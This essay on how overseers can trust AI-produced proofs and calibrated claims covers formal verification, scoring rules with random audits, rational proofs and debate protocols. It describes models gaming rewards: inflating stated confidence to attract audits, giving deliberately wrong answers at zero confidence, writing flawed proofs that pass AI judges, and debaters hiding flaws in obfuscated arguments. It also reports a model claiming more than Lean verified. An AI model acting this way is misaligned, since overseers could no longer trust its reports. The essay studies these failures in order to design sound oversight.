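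In 2026 Abram Demski and Anson Berns began trying to translate total trust into this setting. They model human science and philosophy as one logical inductor and an improving AI as another, and ask when the first can justifiably trust the second. The translation gives a criterion of trustworthiness. Berns has mostly looked for proposals that fail it, and Demski for proposals that meet it.

The question is promising, but the work is unfinished and does not yet give an overseer an established theorem to rely on. Demski released notes, chat logs and recordings while still writing up the results, and warned readers to expect errors. Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the mathematics and checked it in Lean, but Demski had not read the Lean proofs or even the formal statements. Several times, discussing the proofs with the model revealed large gaps between what it had claimed and what Lean had verified.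 The setup also leaves out self-fulfilling predictions and does not cover whether a trained model pursues the goal it was trained on.

### Believing a proof nobody has understood

Even an overseer who defers sensibly gets only a credence in the claim, with no idea why it is true. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case. The organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library announced their "full confidence" in the proof a day after its release, according to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

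The two statements are compatible because one is about credence and the other about understanding. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) warns of "odorless" proofs, which pass every formal test but give little insight into the field around them. Such a proof can justify a credence near 1 even if the reader learns almost nothing from it. Several philosophers and mathematicians still object to relying on such proofs, and some of their objections also affect the credence.

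**Proofs should free the reader from trusting others.** De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof gives a reason to believe a theorem that does not depend on anyone's testimony, because a mathematician can in principle check it alone. The proof must be intelligible and shareable for this to be possible, and millions of lines of machine-written code are neither. They grant that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians routinely trust one another outside their own fields.

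Testimony can support a high credence. People who cannot read a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem are still right to be confident in it. But proofs that need no trust still have a practical advantage. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran calls a proof transferable if an expert would be convinced just by considering its steps. Cole's factorization of 2^67 − 1 is transferable, since anyone can multiply the two factors. A reader shown ten passed rounds of the Miller–Rabin primality test also has to know how the bases were chosen, so that evidence isn't transferable. An overseer who suspects that a model has other aims therefore has good reason to ask for evidence that would be convincing no matter who produced it.

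In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman starts from Descartes's method of accepting nothing until one is fully convinced of it. Mathematicians can hold to this standard because the objects they study are abstract. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he does not know they are true until he has studied them himself.

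This does not change credence, since Friedman already believes the results. His standard suits someone who wants to become a better mathematician, because trying to refute a claim sharpens one's intuition about it. An overseer with thousands of claims to judge cannot apply it to each one, but it is still a reason to count sources carefully. If ten people believe a theorem because they all trust the same certificate, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the certificate.

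**A computer's output is empirical evidence.** In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected to the proof of the four color theorem, which relied on a computer to check a huge number of cases. No mathematician had seen the whole proof, and Tymoczko argued that a computer experiment filled the gap. People could therefore know the theorem only from experience, whereas a traditional proof gives knowledge by reasoning alone. As Tanswell and Berg recount in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that traditional proofs also depend on the empirical assumption that people calculated correctly.

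The reply seems decisive for an overseer, whose credence in a theorem should depend on how likely the process used to establish it was to go wrong. A computer can be more reliable than a person at routine calculation. Whether the resulting belief is a priori, meaning independent of experience, should not affect the overseer's credence.

**No record shows that a model follows our rules.** Tanswell and Berg's own argument adapts a puzzle from Ludwig Wittgenstein and Saul Kripke. It has four steps:

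1. A language model learns from finitely many examples.
2. Any finite set of examples fits many different rules. A model might have learned addition, or a rule that matches addition except that 2 + 2 = 5 on line 1,389 of a proof.
3. So however reliable a model has been, its next answer may follow a different rule from ours.
4. Mathematical justification requires more than a high probability, so a model's output alone can never provide it.

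Tanswell and Berg allow that one could be "almost completely certain" of a model's answer. Their argument therefore concerns a special kind of justification, and it rules out only a credence of exactly 1. An overseer who gives one chance in 10,000 to a strange rule affecting this proof can still have a credence of 0.9999, if everything else is in order. Tanswell and Berg also raise the objection that human mathematicians learn from finitely many examples too. That objection seems right for credence, that is, for deciding how to bet.

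A practical version of the worry remains, because some systems do depart from addition outside the range people usually test. Tanswell and Berg report that Google's calculator gave 0 for 999,999,999,999,999 − 999,999,999,999,998, because of how it handles large numbers. A thousand correct sums with small numbers would not have revealed this error. They also argue that a language model's proofs are harder to check than human ones, partly because flawed arguments can be long, detailed and professionally written. If flawed and correct proofs read equally well, good writing should not raise the overseer's credence.

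In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which mathematicians read it, criticize it, generalize it and use it in other work. DeMillo and Lipton now apply this to AI. They argue that nobody can absorb millions of lines of formal proof, so a machine-checked proof that nobody can read "fails to function as a proof at all". They complain that it transmits a single bit, verified or not verified.

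A single bit of information, such as a verifier's yes or no, can change an overseer's credence a great deal, perhaps from 0.3 to 0.99. DeMillo and Lipton themselves accept that machine verification offers grounds for rational inference, as long as nobody defers to it merely because of its source.

Their account of the social process holds up well as a point about evidence. If hundreds of people have studied and used an ordinary proof, someone would probably have reported any serious error, so the absence of complaints is a reason to trust it. That reason doesn't apply to the 200-page proof that nobody has read, so the overseer has to get comparable assurance from reviews, audits or a formal check.

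DeMillo and Lipton are also right that understanding a proof is useful in ways that credence in a single statement is not. Suppose the overseer is 99% sure of a theorem and then needs a version with one condition removed. Someone who understands the proof can see whether it used that condition, but an overseer who doesn't has to ask the model again and judge the new claim from the beginning.

The objection about specification affects credence most directly. By Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, equals 2. The total is 2 for a cube, but 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Mathematicians took about a century to work out a definition that excluded such cases. A model that formalizes a conjecture has to make similar choices about definitions, and one wrong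 choice can result in a valid proof of a different statement.

More formal proof cannot fully remove this doubt. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) extends a point that the philosopher James Fetzer made about computer programs in the 1980s. Checking mechanically that a formal statement matches an informal question requires a second formal statement of the question, and someone then has to judge whether that second statement matches the question.

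In the earlier example, the overseer had credence 0.8 that the formal translation of the conjecture was faithful. Even if a perfect proof checker accepted the proof, the overseer's credence that the model had proved the intended conjecture would still be 0.8. If the conjecture would still be true with probability 0.9 when the translation is wrong, the overseer's credence in the conjecture would be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. To raise the 0.8, somebody has to understand the statement and its definitions, which is usually far less work than understanding the proof.

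## Scoring a model's credences when few claims can be checked

An overseer usually has only the probability a model states, which can differ from the model's credence. A model trained to get its proofs accepted might state a 95% probability that a proof is correct when its credence is 60%. The overseer can discourage this by basing the model's reward on both the stated probability and whether the claim turns out to be true. The expected reward has to be highest when the model states its actual credence, even if the overseer checks only a few claims.

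### Rewards that favor the honest number

Suppose the model states probability r for a claim, and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A simple reward would be r for a true claim and 1 − r for a false one. This reward encourages exaggeration, because a model whose credence is 0.6 earns 0.52 on average by stating 0.6 but 0.60 by stating 1.

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the highest expected reward for reporting its real credence. The Brier score is strictly proper, as the earlier discussion of accuracy showed, so a model rewarded by 1 − (r − y)² expects a lower reward if it reports anything else. If the model's credence is p, its expected reward for reporting r is 1 − p + 2pr − r², which is (r − p)² less than for reporting p. With a credence of 0.6, the expected reward is 0.76 for reporting 0.6 and 0.60 for reporting 1.

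I. J. Good's logarithmic rule gives a score of ln r if the claim is true and ln(1 − r) if it is false. The expected score has slope p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero only at r = p, so this rule is also strictly proper. The two rules differ most near certainty. If a model with credence 0.9999 states 0.99, its expected score falls by about 0.0001 under the Brier rule and 0.0095 under the logarithmic rule, roughly a hundred times as much. The logarithmic rule therefore suits an overseer who needs to tell nearly certain claims apart. But its penalties have no limit, so a single false claim stated at 100% gets a score of minus infinity.

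A quiz proposed by Adam Kalai and colleagues helps explain why such rules work. In a quiz with threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only if one's credence is above 0.75. Stating a probability r amounts to answering every quiz with a threshold below r and skipping the others. A model that overstates its credence answers some quizzes that lower its expected score, and one that understates it skips some that would raise it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging the quiz scores over thresholds produces a proper rule. If the weight on threshold t is 2(1 − t), the average is 1 − (1 − r)² for a correct answer and −r² for a wrong one. This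 is the Brier reward with one point taken off for wrong answers.

### Paying only for audited claims

Suppose the overseer can audit one claim in 20. It chooses the claims at random after the model has stated its probabilities, and gives the Brier reward only on those. The expected reward for each claim is then a twentieth of what it would be if every claim were audited, but the same stated probability still maximizes it.

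An overseer may want to audit some claims, such as those it plans to build on, more often than others. It can keep the scoring rule proper by dividing each audited score by the probability q of auditing that claim. A score of S then has an expected value of q × S/q = S for any q above zero.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, proves this for markets in which experts forecast the results of several actions and the decision maker takes only one. In their example, a manager will hire one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance, while an expert believes the figures are 70% and 80%. The expert can profit from correcting the market only if the manager hires A, and so has a motive to understate B's chance. Dividing the score by the probability of the hire removes that motive, provided each developer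 has some chance of being hired. Similarly, if the overseer will never audit a certain kind of claim, the score can't depend on whether such claims are true, so no scoring rule can make honest reports about them strictly best.

Dividing each audited reward by the audit probability q increases the variance of the model's score. Suppose a model has, and reports, credence 0.8 in each of 1,000 independent claims. The Brier reward is 0.96 for a true claim and 0.36 for a false one, or 0.84 on average. If q is 1 in 100, the model receives 96 or 36 points on about ten claims and nothing on the rest. Its average score per claim has a standard deviation of about 0.28, which is too large for the overseer to distinguish it reliably from a much worse model. If the overseer instead starts every claim at zero and deducts (r − y)²/q for those it audits, the incentive is the same and the standard deviation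 falls to about 0.09, but the largest possible deduction still grows without limit as q approaches zero.

### When auditing confident claims backfires

It seems sensible to audit confident claims more often, since those are the ones an overseer is most likely to use. Suppose the overseer audits a claim stated at r with probability r, pays the ordinary Brier reward if it does, and pays nothing otherwise. It does not divide by r. The model's expected reward is now

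r × (1 − p + 2pr − r²)

The slope of this expression is 1 − p + 4pr − 3r², which is zero at

r = [2p + √(4p² + 3(1 − p))] / 3

For a credence of 0.6, this gives a report of (1.2 + 1.625)/3, or about 0.94. Reporting 0.6 honestly gives an average score of 0.6 × 0.76 ≈ 0.46, while reporting 0.94 gives 0.61. Exaggerating lowers the average score on each audited claim, but raises the overall average because more claims are audited.

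Even a model that is certain a claim is false does best by reporting 0.58. An overseer who knew the formula could work out the model's credence from some of these reports, but the best report is 1 for every credence of two thirds or more. The overseer therefore couldn't tell a credence of 0.7 from one of 0.99.

Replacing the reward with a penalty of (r − y)² on audited claims reverses the problem. A claim given credence 0 is never audited or penalized, so the model does best by stating 0 for every claim.

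### Fewer audits when a check is exact

So far we have assumed that the model gains only from accuracy. It may also gain from reporting a high credence, whether or not it is accurate, as a student gains from a high grade. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, study a home exam in which students report their own scores and the teacher can retest only a few students. They require a grading scheme in which honesty is each student's best policy whatever the others do, and no honest student ever gets less than the score they earned.

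An overseer could face the same problem with a model that has run a program on 100 test cases and reports the share t that passed. Rerunning all the tests would reveal the exact share. The mechanism has a cutoff γ and a maximum penalty ξ:

- For a report of γ or less, the overseer does not audit and gives a grade of γ.
- For a report t above γ, the overseer audits with probability (t − γ)/(t + ξ). The grade is t unless an audit shows that the report was false, in which case it is −ξ.

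Take γ = 0.5 and ξ = 1. A report of 0.9 leads to an audit with probability 0.4/1.9, or 21%. A model that falsely reports 0.9 gets 0.9 the other 79% of the time and −1 when caught, for an average of 0.79 × 0.9 − 0.21 × 1 = 0.5. The audit probability makes every lie above the cutoff earn exactly γ on average:

t − [(t − γ)/(t + ξ)] × (t + ξ) = γ

An honest model gets at least γ, so it never gains by lying. The drawback is that a model whose true share is 0.3 gets a grade of 0.5. Raising the cutoff reduces audits but inflates more grades. In an example based on US tax brackets, raising it from 0.6 to 0.75, with no penalty beyond a grade of zero, cuts audits from 30% of taxpayers to 14.6% and inflates the average grade by 0.003. Meir and colleagues prove that no mechanism meeting their requirements can do better on audits and inflation at once. A harsher penalty also reduces audits. With ξ =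 0, the report of 0.9 would need an audit 44% of the time instead of 21%.

This mechanism fails when the model reports a credence in a single claim. An honest model might report 0.9, but an audit can return only 1 (true) or 0 (false), so the overseer would punish every honest report like this that it audited. Meir and colleagues call such verification noisy, and their solutions all use scoring rules.

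The simplest one again audits a claim stated at r with probability r. An unaudited claim earns 1/4 + r, and an audited one earns 2y − 3/4, which is 1.25 if it is true and −0.75 if it is false. The expected payment is

r(2p − 3/4) + (1 − r)(1/4 + r) = 1/4 + 2pr − r²

This is highest at r = p. A model with credence 0.6 now scores 0.61 by reporting 0.6 and 0.49 by reporting 0.94. The audit probability is the same one that backfired earlier, but the scores given to unaudited claims now cancel the advantage of attracting audits.

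Meir and colleagues show that if the overseer scored unaudited claims at their stated value plus a constant, and applied a quadratic score to the others, honesty would be optimal only if the overseer audited everything. The version that works still audits half of all claims when credences are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A variant needs only a tenth as many audits, but an audited claim then scores −79.75 if it is true and −99.75 if it is false, with larger rewards on unaudited claims to compensate. As with dividing by q, an overseer who audits rarely has to use larger rewards and penalties.

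### Rational proofs

Scoring rules can also elicit the answer to a computation that the overseer could never repeat. In a rational proof, introduced in *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012), a powerful prover reports an answer and a much weaker verifier pays for it. The expected payment is highest when the answer is correct.

Suppose a circuit takes 30 input bits and accepts some of its roughly one billion possible inputs. The overseer wants to know what fraction it accepts:

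1. The model reports a fraction r.
2. The overseer picks one input at random and runs the circuit on it.
3. The overseer pays 1 − (r − y)² dollars, where y is 1 if the circuit accepted that input and 0 if it did not.

If the true fraction is p, y is 1 with probability p. By the same algebra as before, the model maximizes its expected payment by reporting exactly p. The overseer runs the circuit only once, even though a single run by itself would reveal almost nothing about p. Azar and Micali use this method to handle every problem in the class #P, which includes counting the solutions of a logical formula. With more rounds of questions, the method handles harder problems.

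The weakness is that small errors are barely penalized, since an error of δ costs the model only δ² dollars. Reporting 47% for a circuit that accepts 25% of its inputs costs about 5 cents, and an error of one percentage point costs a hundredth of a cent. Miscounting by a single input costs less than a billionth of a billionth of a dollar, yet that input could be the only one on which a program fails. A model could also skip the exact count, try 100 random inputs and report the fraction accepted. For the circuit that accepts 25%, it would lose about a fifth of a cent on average, which may well be less than the exact count would cost.

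Later work therefore measures how much payment the prover loses by giving a wrong answer. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015), in *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, call this the utility gap. Their definition allows the prover to lose little for small deviations that still lead the verifier to the right answer, but requires a large loss for misleading the verifier. The gap is constant if the loss stays above a fixed share of the budget however long the problem is, and negligible if the loss may shrink exponentially with the problem's length.

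Their verifier questions several provers separately and compares the answers. The provers share the payment and can agree on a strategy beforehand, but they cannot communicate once the questions begin. With a constant gap, these protocols can settle any yes-or-no problem for which a proposed solution takes at most exponential time to check, using only two provers and three rounds of messages. Under standard assumptions, a single prover cannot settle all of these problems.

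*Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2018) reduces the verifier's work further, in some protocols to time that grows only logarithmically with the input's length. It also shows when a verifier can do without payments. Suppose true statements earn at least 80 cents of a one-dollar budget on average, and false ones at most 60 cents whatever the provers do. Instead of paying, the verifier can accept a statement with probability equal to the payment in dollars. Over many repetitions, it will accept true statements at least 80% of the time and false ones at most 60%, so it can tell them apart even if the provers do not care about money.

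These results are strong, but they apply to precisely defined computations, and an overseer with a 200-page proof in ordinary language has no random input to test.

### Training models with scoring rules

Developers can also build a scoring rule into the reward used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, the usual reward for reasoning is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) subtract the Brier score from this reward, giving y − (r − y)², the same rule as the averaged quiz. They note that an answer is already right or wrong once the model has produced it, but that a predictor with limited computation can still be uncertain which it is. This is logical uncertainty, and their method trains a model to quantify it.

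Here the model chooses both its answer and its stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its real credence in it.

The reward for correctness is essential. Without it, the expected reward is −p(1 − p), so a model can get the maximum of 0 by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a credence of 0. When Tan and colleagues trained a small model on the Brier or logarithmic score alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero. In some of their runs with badly designed rewards, the model ended up answering "Unknown" with confidence 0.

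Giving the Brier score too much weight causes a subtler failure, because it can reward deliberately wrong answers. At double weight the expected reward for an honest attempt is p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. On a hard question, a deliberately wrong answer given with credence zero then scores higthan an honest attempt. When Tan and colleagues removed some of the evidence from questions, double weight lowered accuracy from 63% to 53% on the easy ones and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. Accuracy fell to zero on one set of mathematics problems and hardly changed on another. Any weight up to 1 is safe in theory, and at a weight of 1 accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. The logarithmic score at full weight creates the same incentive for any p below about 0.65. It did no visible harm at about a fifth of that weight, and limiting how extreme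 the stated probabilities can be would remove the incentive.

A well-designed reward improves calibration a great deal. Finlay and colleagues score confidence stated before the work as well as after it, and their results are similar to those of Damani and colleagues. The table gives the expected calibration error, where lower is better.

| Model and test | Correctness reward only | With Brier scoring |
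|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, 7 billion parameters, questions with some evidence removed | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| The same models on unfamiliar tasks | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Damani and colleagues, trained and tested on mathematics | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| The same models on unfamiliar tasks | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30 billion parameters, mathematics | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| The same models on obscure factual questions | 0.94 | 0.40 |

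Accuracy on the training tasks fell by less than two percentage points in each case. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

The rows for unfamiliar tasks matter most to an overseer, who can train a model only on claims with known answers but needs its credence in claims that are hard to check. On those tasks, the training removed about half of the error, but a good deal remained. The models were right only about 5% of the time on the obscure factual questions. Damani and colleagues also found that their models sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. All these models are small by late-2026 standards, and nobody in these studies tested them on research problems, so it is not yet known whether such training would correct the overconfidence that a much larger model showed on open conjectures in geometric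 analysis.

An overseer who worries more about overconfidence than underconfidence can choose a scoring rule that penalizes it more. One rule tested by Tan and colleagues gives a model that reports credence r a score of r for a correct answer and r + ln(1 − r) for a wrong one. The rule is strictly proper, but a report slightly above the real credence lowers the expected score more than one equally far below it. Models trained with rules of this kind tended to be less overconfident. The extra caution can also reduce accuracy. On one set of mathematics problems, this rule lowered accuracy on the easy ones from 53% to 33%.

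### What the incentives take for granted

All of these schemes assume that the model maximizes its score. Training may only approximate this, and a model may have other aims. Suppose a model with credence p also gains b × r from being believed when it reports r. If the overseer audits every claim, the model's best report is p + b/2, so a small b does little harm. If the overseer audits one claim in 20 and does not divide the score by the audit probability, the best report is p + 10b. With b = 0.02, a model with credence 0.6 then reports 0.8. Dividing by the audit probability lowers the report to 0.61, but only if the model responds to its average score and not to the spread of scores.

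The audit must also be accurate. Under a proper scoring rule, a model gets the highest expected score by reporting the probability that the auditor will approve its claim. Suppose the auditor is an AI judge that passes 85% of correct proofs and 29% of flawed ones, like the one described earlier. A model with credence 0.95 in its proof should report 0.82, and one with credence 0.1 should report 0.35. An overseer who knows both error rates can work out the model's credence from its report. But training against such an auditor also rewards the model for writing flawed proofs that pass, which changes the error rates.

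Auditors also need an incentive to check claims. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, analyze this problem, known in blockchain research as the verifier's dilemma. If provers are honest and checking takes effort, a paid auditor does best by approving everything without looking, and then nothing keeps the provers honest. Suppose a check costs the auditor $10 and finding an error pays $500. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 2% of claims contain errors, which becomes less likely as the model improves. One remedy is to plant known errors. If 5% of the claims sent to the auditor contain one, a careful check earns at least $25 on average, however good the model is.

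As with track records, the model must not be able to tell which claims the overseer will audit, or it could be honest only on those. The random draw must also give every kind of claim a real chance of being audited, including those that take the most work to check. An overseer with 1,000 proofs of 200 pages each might have time for only two full audits. Dividing by the audit probability would then multiply each audited proof's score by 500, and the result would depend almost entirely on which two proofs were drawn. To learn more from the same amount of reading, the overseer would have to check parts of many proofs instead of the whole of two.

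## Critics and debate: checking part of an argument

An overseer with time to read 400 pages could read one random page from each of 400 long proofs instead of two proofs in full. That would give a fair estimate of how often a page contains an error, but very little information about any one proof. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and, if it is flawed, exactly one of them is wrong. Ten random steps from a flawed proof would include the wrong one with probability 1%. If all ten steps turn out to be correct, an overseer whose credence in the proof was 0.6 should raise it only to about 0.602. The overseer would have to read 500 steps for an even chance of finding the flaw. The overseer must also pick the steps, because a model that picked them could leave out the flawed one, as with selective heuristic arguments.

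Random checks work much better on arguments that fail only if many steps are wrong. If 100 of an argument's 1,000 steps were wrong, ten random checks would find at least one error about 65% of the time.

Even reading every step may leave a reader unsure of a long proof. If the reader is 99.9% sure of each of 1,000 steps, and the doubts are independent, their credence that every step is correct should be only 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. To be 95% sure of the whole proof, they would need to be about 99.995% sure of each step.

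When a critic points to a flaw in an argument, the overseer can confirm the error by reading only the step the critic names. But if the critic reports no errors, the overseer has no particular step to check.

### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but any prover has only a small probability of convincing it of a false one. The verifier does not pay the prover, as it would in a rational proof.

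Suppose a prover tells a colour-blind person that two balls have different colours. The colour-blind person hides the balls, randomly decides whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. If the balls were identical, the prover could only guess, and would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

Complexity theorists have shown that such questioning can verify computations far too long for the verifier to run. The PCP theorem also shows how to rewrite the solution to a problem so that reading three randomly chosen bits gives a real chance of exposing a false one. This would solve the problem of the single bad step. However, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that these results need a mathematically exact definition of the task and fail if the verifier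 has to consult a black box, such as a person's judgement of whether a step is convincing.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) offers a partial way around this. Its protocols let a verifier check a single prover with few human judgements, provided that the result would stay the same if a small fraction of those judgements changed. If the result depends on every judgement, the verifier may have to check them all. This is the case for a proof in ordinary language, since one bad step can invalidate it.

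### Debate over a written argument

Another approach is to use two provers that compete. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Their theoretical results assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras removed this assumption with doubly-efficient debate, which in its simplest form has three steps:

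1. Model A writes out its whole argument, one step per line.
2. Model B names a line that it claims is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that line, using the earlier lines it depends on. If the line is wrong, B wins, and otherwise A wins.

Every objection fails if A's argument is correct, but if A's conclusion is false, at least one line must be wrong, and B can find it by going through the argument. For an argument of T steps, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument. The judge may also question separate copies of a debater that have not seen the rest of the debate, which makes it harder for the debater to keep a false story consistent.

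Debate is a good way to settle a disagreement about the 10^15th digit of π. Suppose that model A outputs 7, model B outputs 4, and the computation takes 10^18 operations. A states what the computer's memory should contain halfway through, and B chooses the half in which it claims A went wrong. After about 60 halvings, the overseer has only one operation to check, though both models have to run the whole computation.

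The method is less suitable for the 200-page proof, because people don't always agree on whether a step is convincing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a version for judges whose answers vary. The number of judgements it needs grows with K², where K is a limit on how sensitive the result is to the judge's answers. If the probability of each answer changes by at most x, the probability of the result changes by at most K times x. For a proof that needs all of its T steps, K is about T, so the debate can take more judgements than reading the proof. Even with K = 1, the judge in the published protocol assesses the disputed step about 20 million times, though a more careful analysis could probably lower that number.

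Model A also has to write out every step in a form a person can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument written this way can be far too long to produce, even when a version an AI can check is short. The debaters would then have to break large steps into smaller ones only where they disagree, which gives a dishonest debater a new opportunity.

### Flaws that nobody can find

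In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano report experiments in which people debated questions, many of them about physics, in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being flawed.

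Lucas was in this position with 2^67 − 1, which his test indicated was composite without giving any factors. An opponent could have claimed that the number was prime because it had no factor below 100 million, none between 100 and 200 million, and so on up to its square root, about 12.1 billion. Only the second of these 122 claims is false, because the smaller of the number's two prime factors is 193,707,721. Lucas could have said that one of the claims was wrong, but not which one. A judge who picked one at random would have found the false claim less than 1% of the time, and would still have had to search up to 100 million numbers to check it.

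Barnes and Christiano use a similar example with a larger number, but doubt that it would fool a judge in practice. The honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so nobody should expect to find the false claim even if there is one. The physics arguments were worse because they had no such feature to distinguish them from honest ones. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends that subclaim in the same way, and repeats this many times. This soon produces enough false but plausible assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

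An honest argument can look the same to the judge, because it is also long and a dishonest critic can insist that it contains an error without saying where. In some of the honest arguments, the judge needed at least 99% confidence in individual steps to favour the right side, and Barnes and Christiano thought that requirement was probably unreasonable. They concluded that such debates are reliable only when random checking would find a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to overturn it.

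### Rewarding doubt without a location

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the honest side can win without finding the flaw. One model, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities:

1. The prover claims that a statement is true or that it is false. The estimator gives a probability that it is true, and the prover earns a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches its claim.
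2. The prover states whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the statement into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including for every combination of them.
4. A random draw from these probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and the answers determine whether the original statement comes out true. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
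5. The prover picks one subclaim, and both models repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
6. At the bottom level, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Suppose the estimator gives a statement a probability of 0.9, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply only 0.5. A prover that says 0.9 is too high gains 0.4 on average, multiplied by a weight that increases at each deeper level.

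Suppose the prover claims that 2^67 − 1 is prime and splits the possible factors into ten ranges. An estimator that has run Lucas's test can answer that exactly one range contains a factor and that each range is equally likely to be the one. It gives "no factor in this range" a probability of 0.9 for each range and the whole claim a probability of 0. If the prover picks a range blindly and bets that 0.9 is too low, then under a direct check it would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the tenth time. Its average gain is zero, so obfuscation no longer helps the prover.

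By the main theorem, if an honest prover can answer every subclaim and splits the statement in a ρ-stable way, its expected total reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels, whatever the estimator does. The theorem also shows that if a prover is right on only a fraction c of questions, some estimator can limit its average reward to c/ρ^(d+1) plus a small error term. The prover therefore does best by answering correctly. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per level. This term is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each split has to produce only a few subclaims.

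A split is ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently and had an error in its main theorem, which a July 2026 revision corrected. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate a stable argument with a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

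A proof is much less stable. Suppose a theorem needs all ten of its lemmas to hold. If each lemma fails 1% of the time, and never two at once, the argument fails 10% of the time, so ρ is 10. Three levels of such splits cover 1,000 steps, and ρ³ is also 1,000. The number of debates needed before the rewards separate honest from dishonest provers grows with ρ^d, so the protocol does no better here than checking steps at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say mathematical proofs are a likely example of arguments that depend too precisely on each part, and suggest requiring them to be machine-checked.

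The protocol is still safe for unstable arguments in the sense that the estimator can win against a false one, but a correct argument may lose too. The protocol therefore seems better suited to a conjecture supported by many separate pieces of evidence than to a 200-page proof.

### How well models grade proofs

All these methods need a critic that can recognise bad steps. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability on 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts had read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. The researchers kept plausible-looking proofs on which repeated runs of a smaller model disagreed, so ordinary proofs should be easier to grade. The last two columns of the table follow from the error rates by Bayes' rule.

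| Grader | Sound proofs rejected | Flawed proofs accepted | A pass multiplies the odds by | A fail divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 21% | 27% | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22% | 29% | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 62% | 1.6 | 10.5 |

An overseer should give more weight to a pass from a strict grader and to a fail from a lenient one. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these rates have probably improved. But 3.0 is close to the 2.9 found earlier for a newer model on a much smaller set of proofs.

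Rejecting a flawed proof is also easier than finding what is wrong with it. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the flawed proofs, but only 55% for reasons that matched the experts' analysis. When it rejected sound proofs, it was nearly always being too strict, for example by objecting to a conventional omission.

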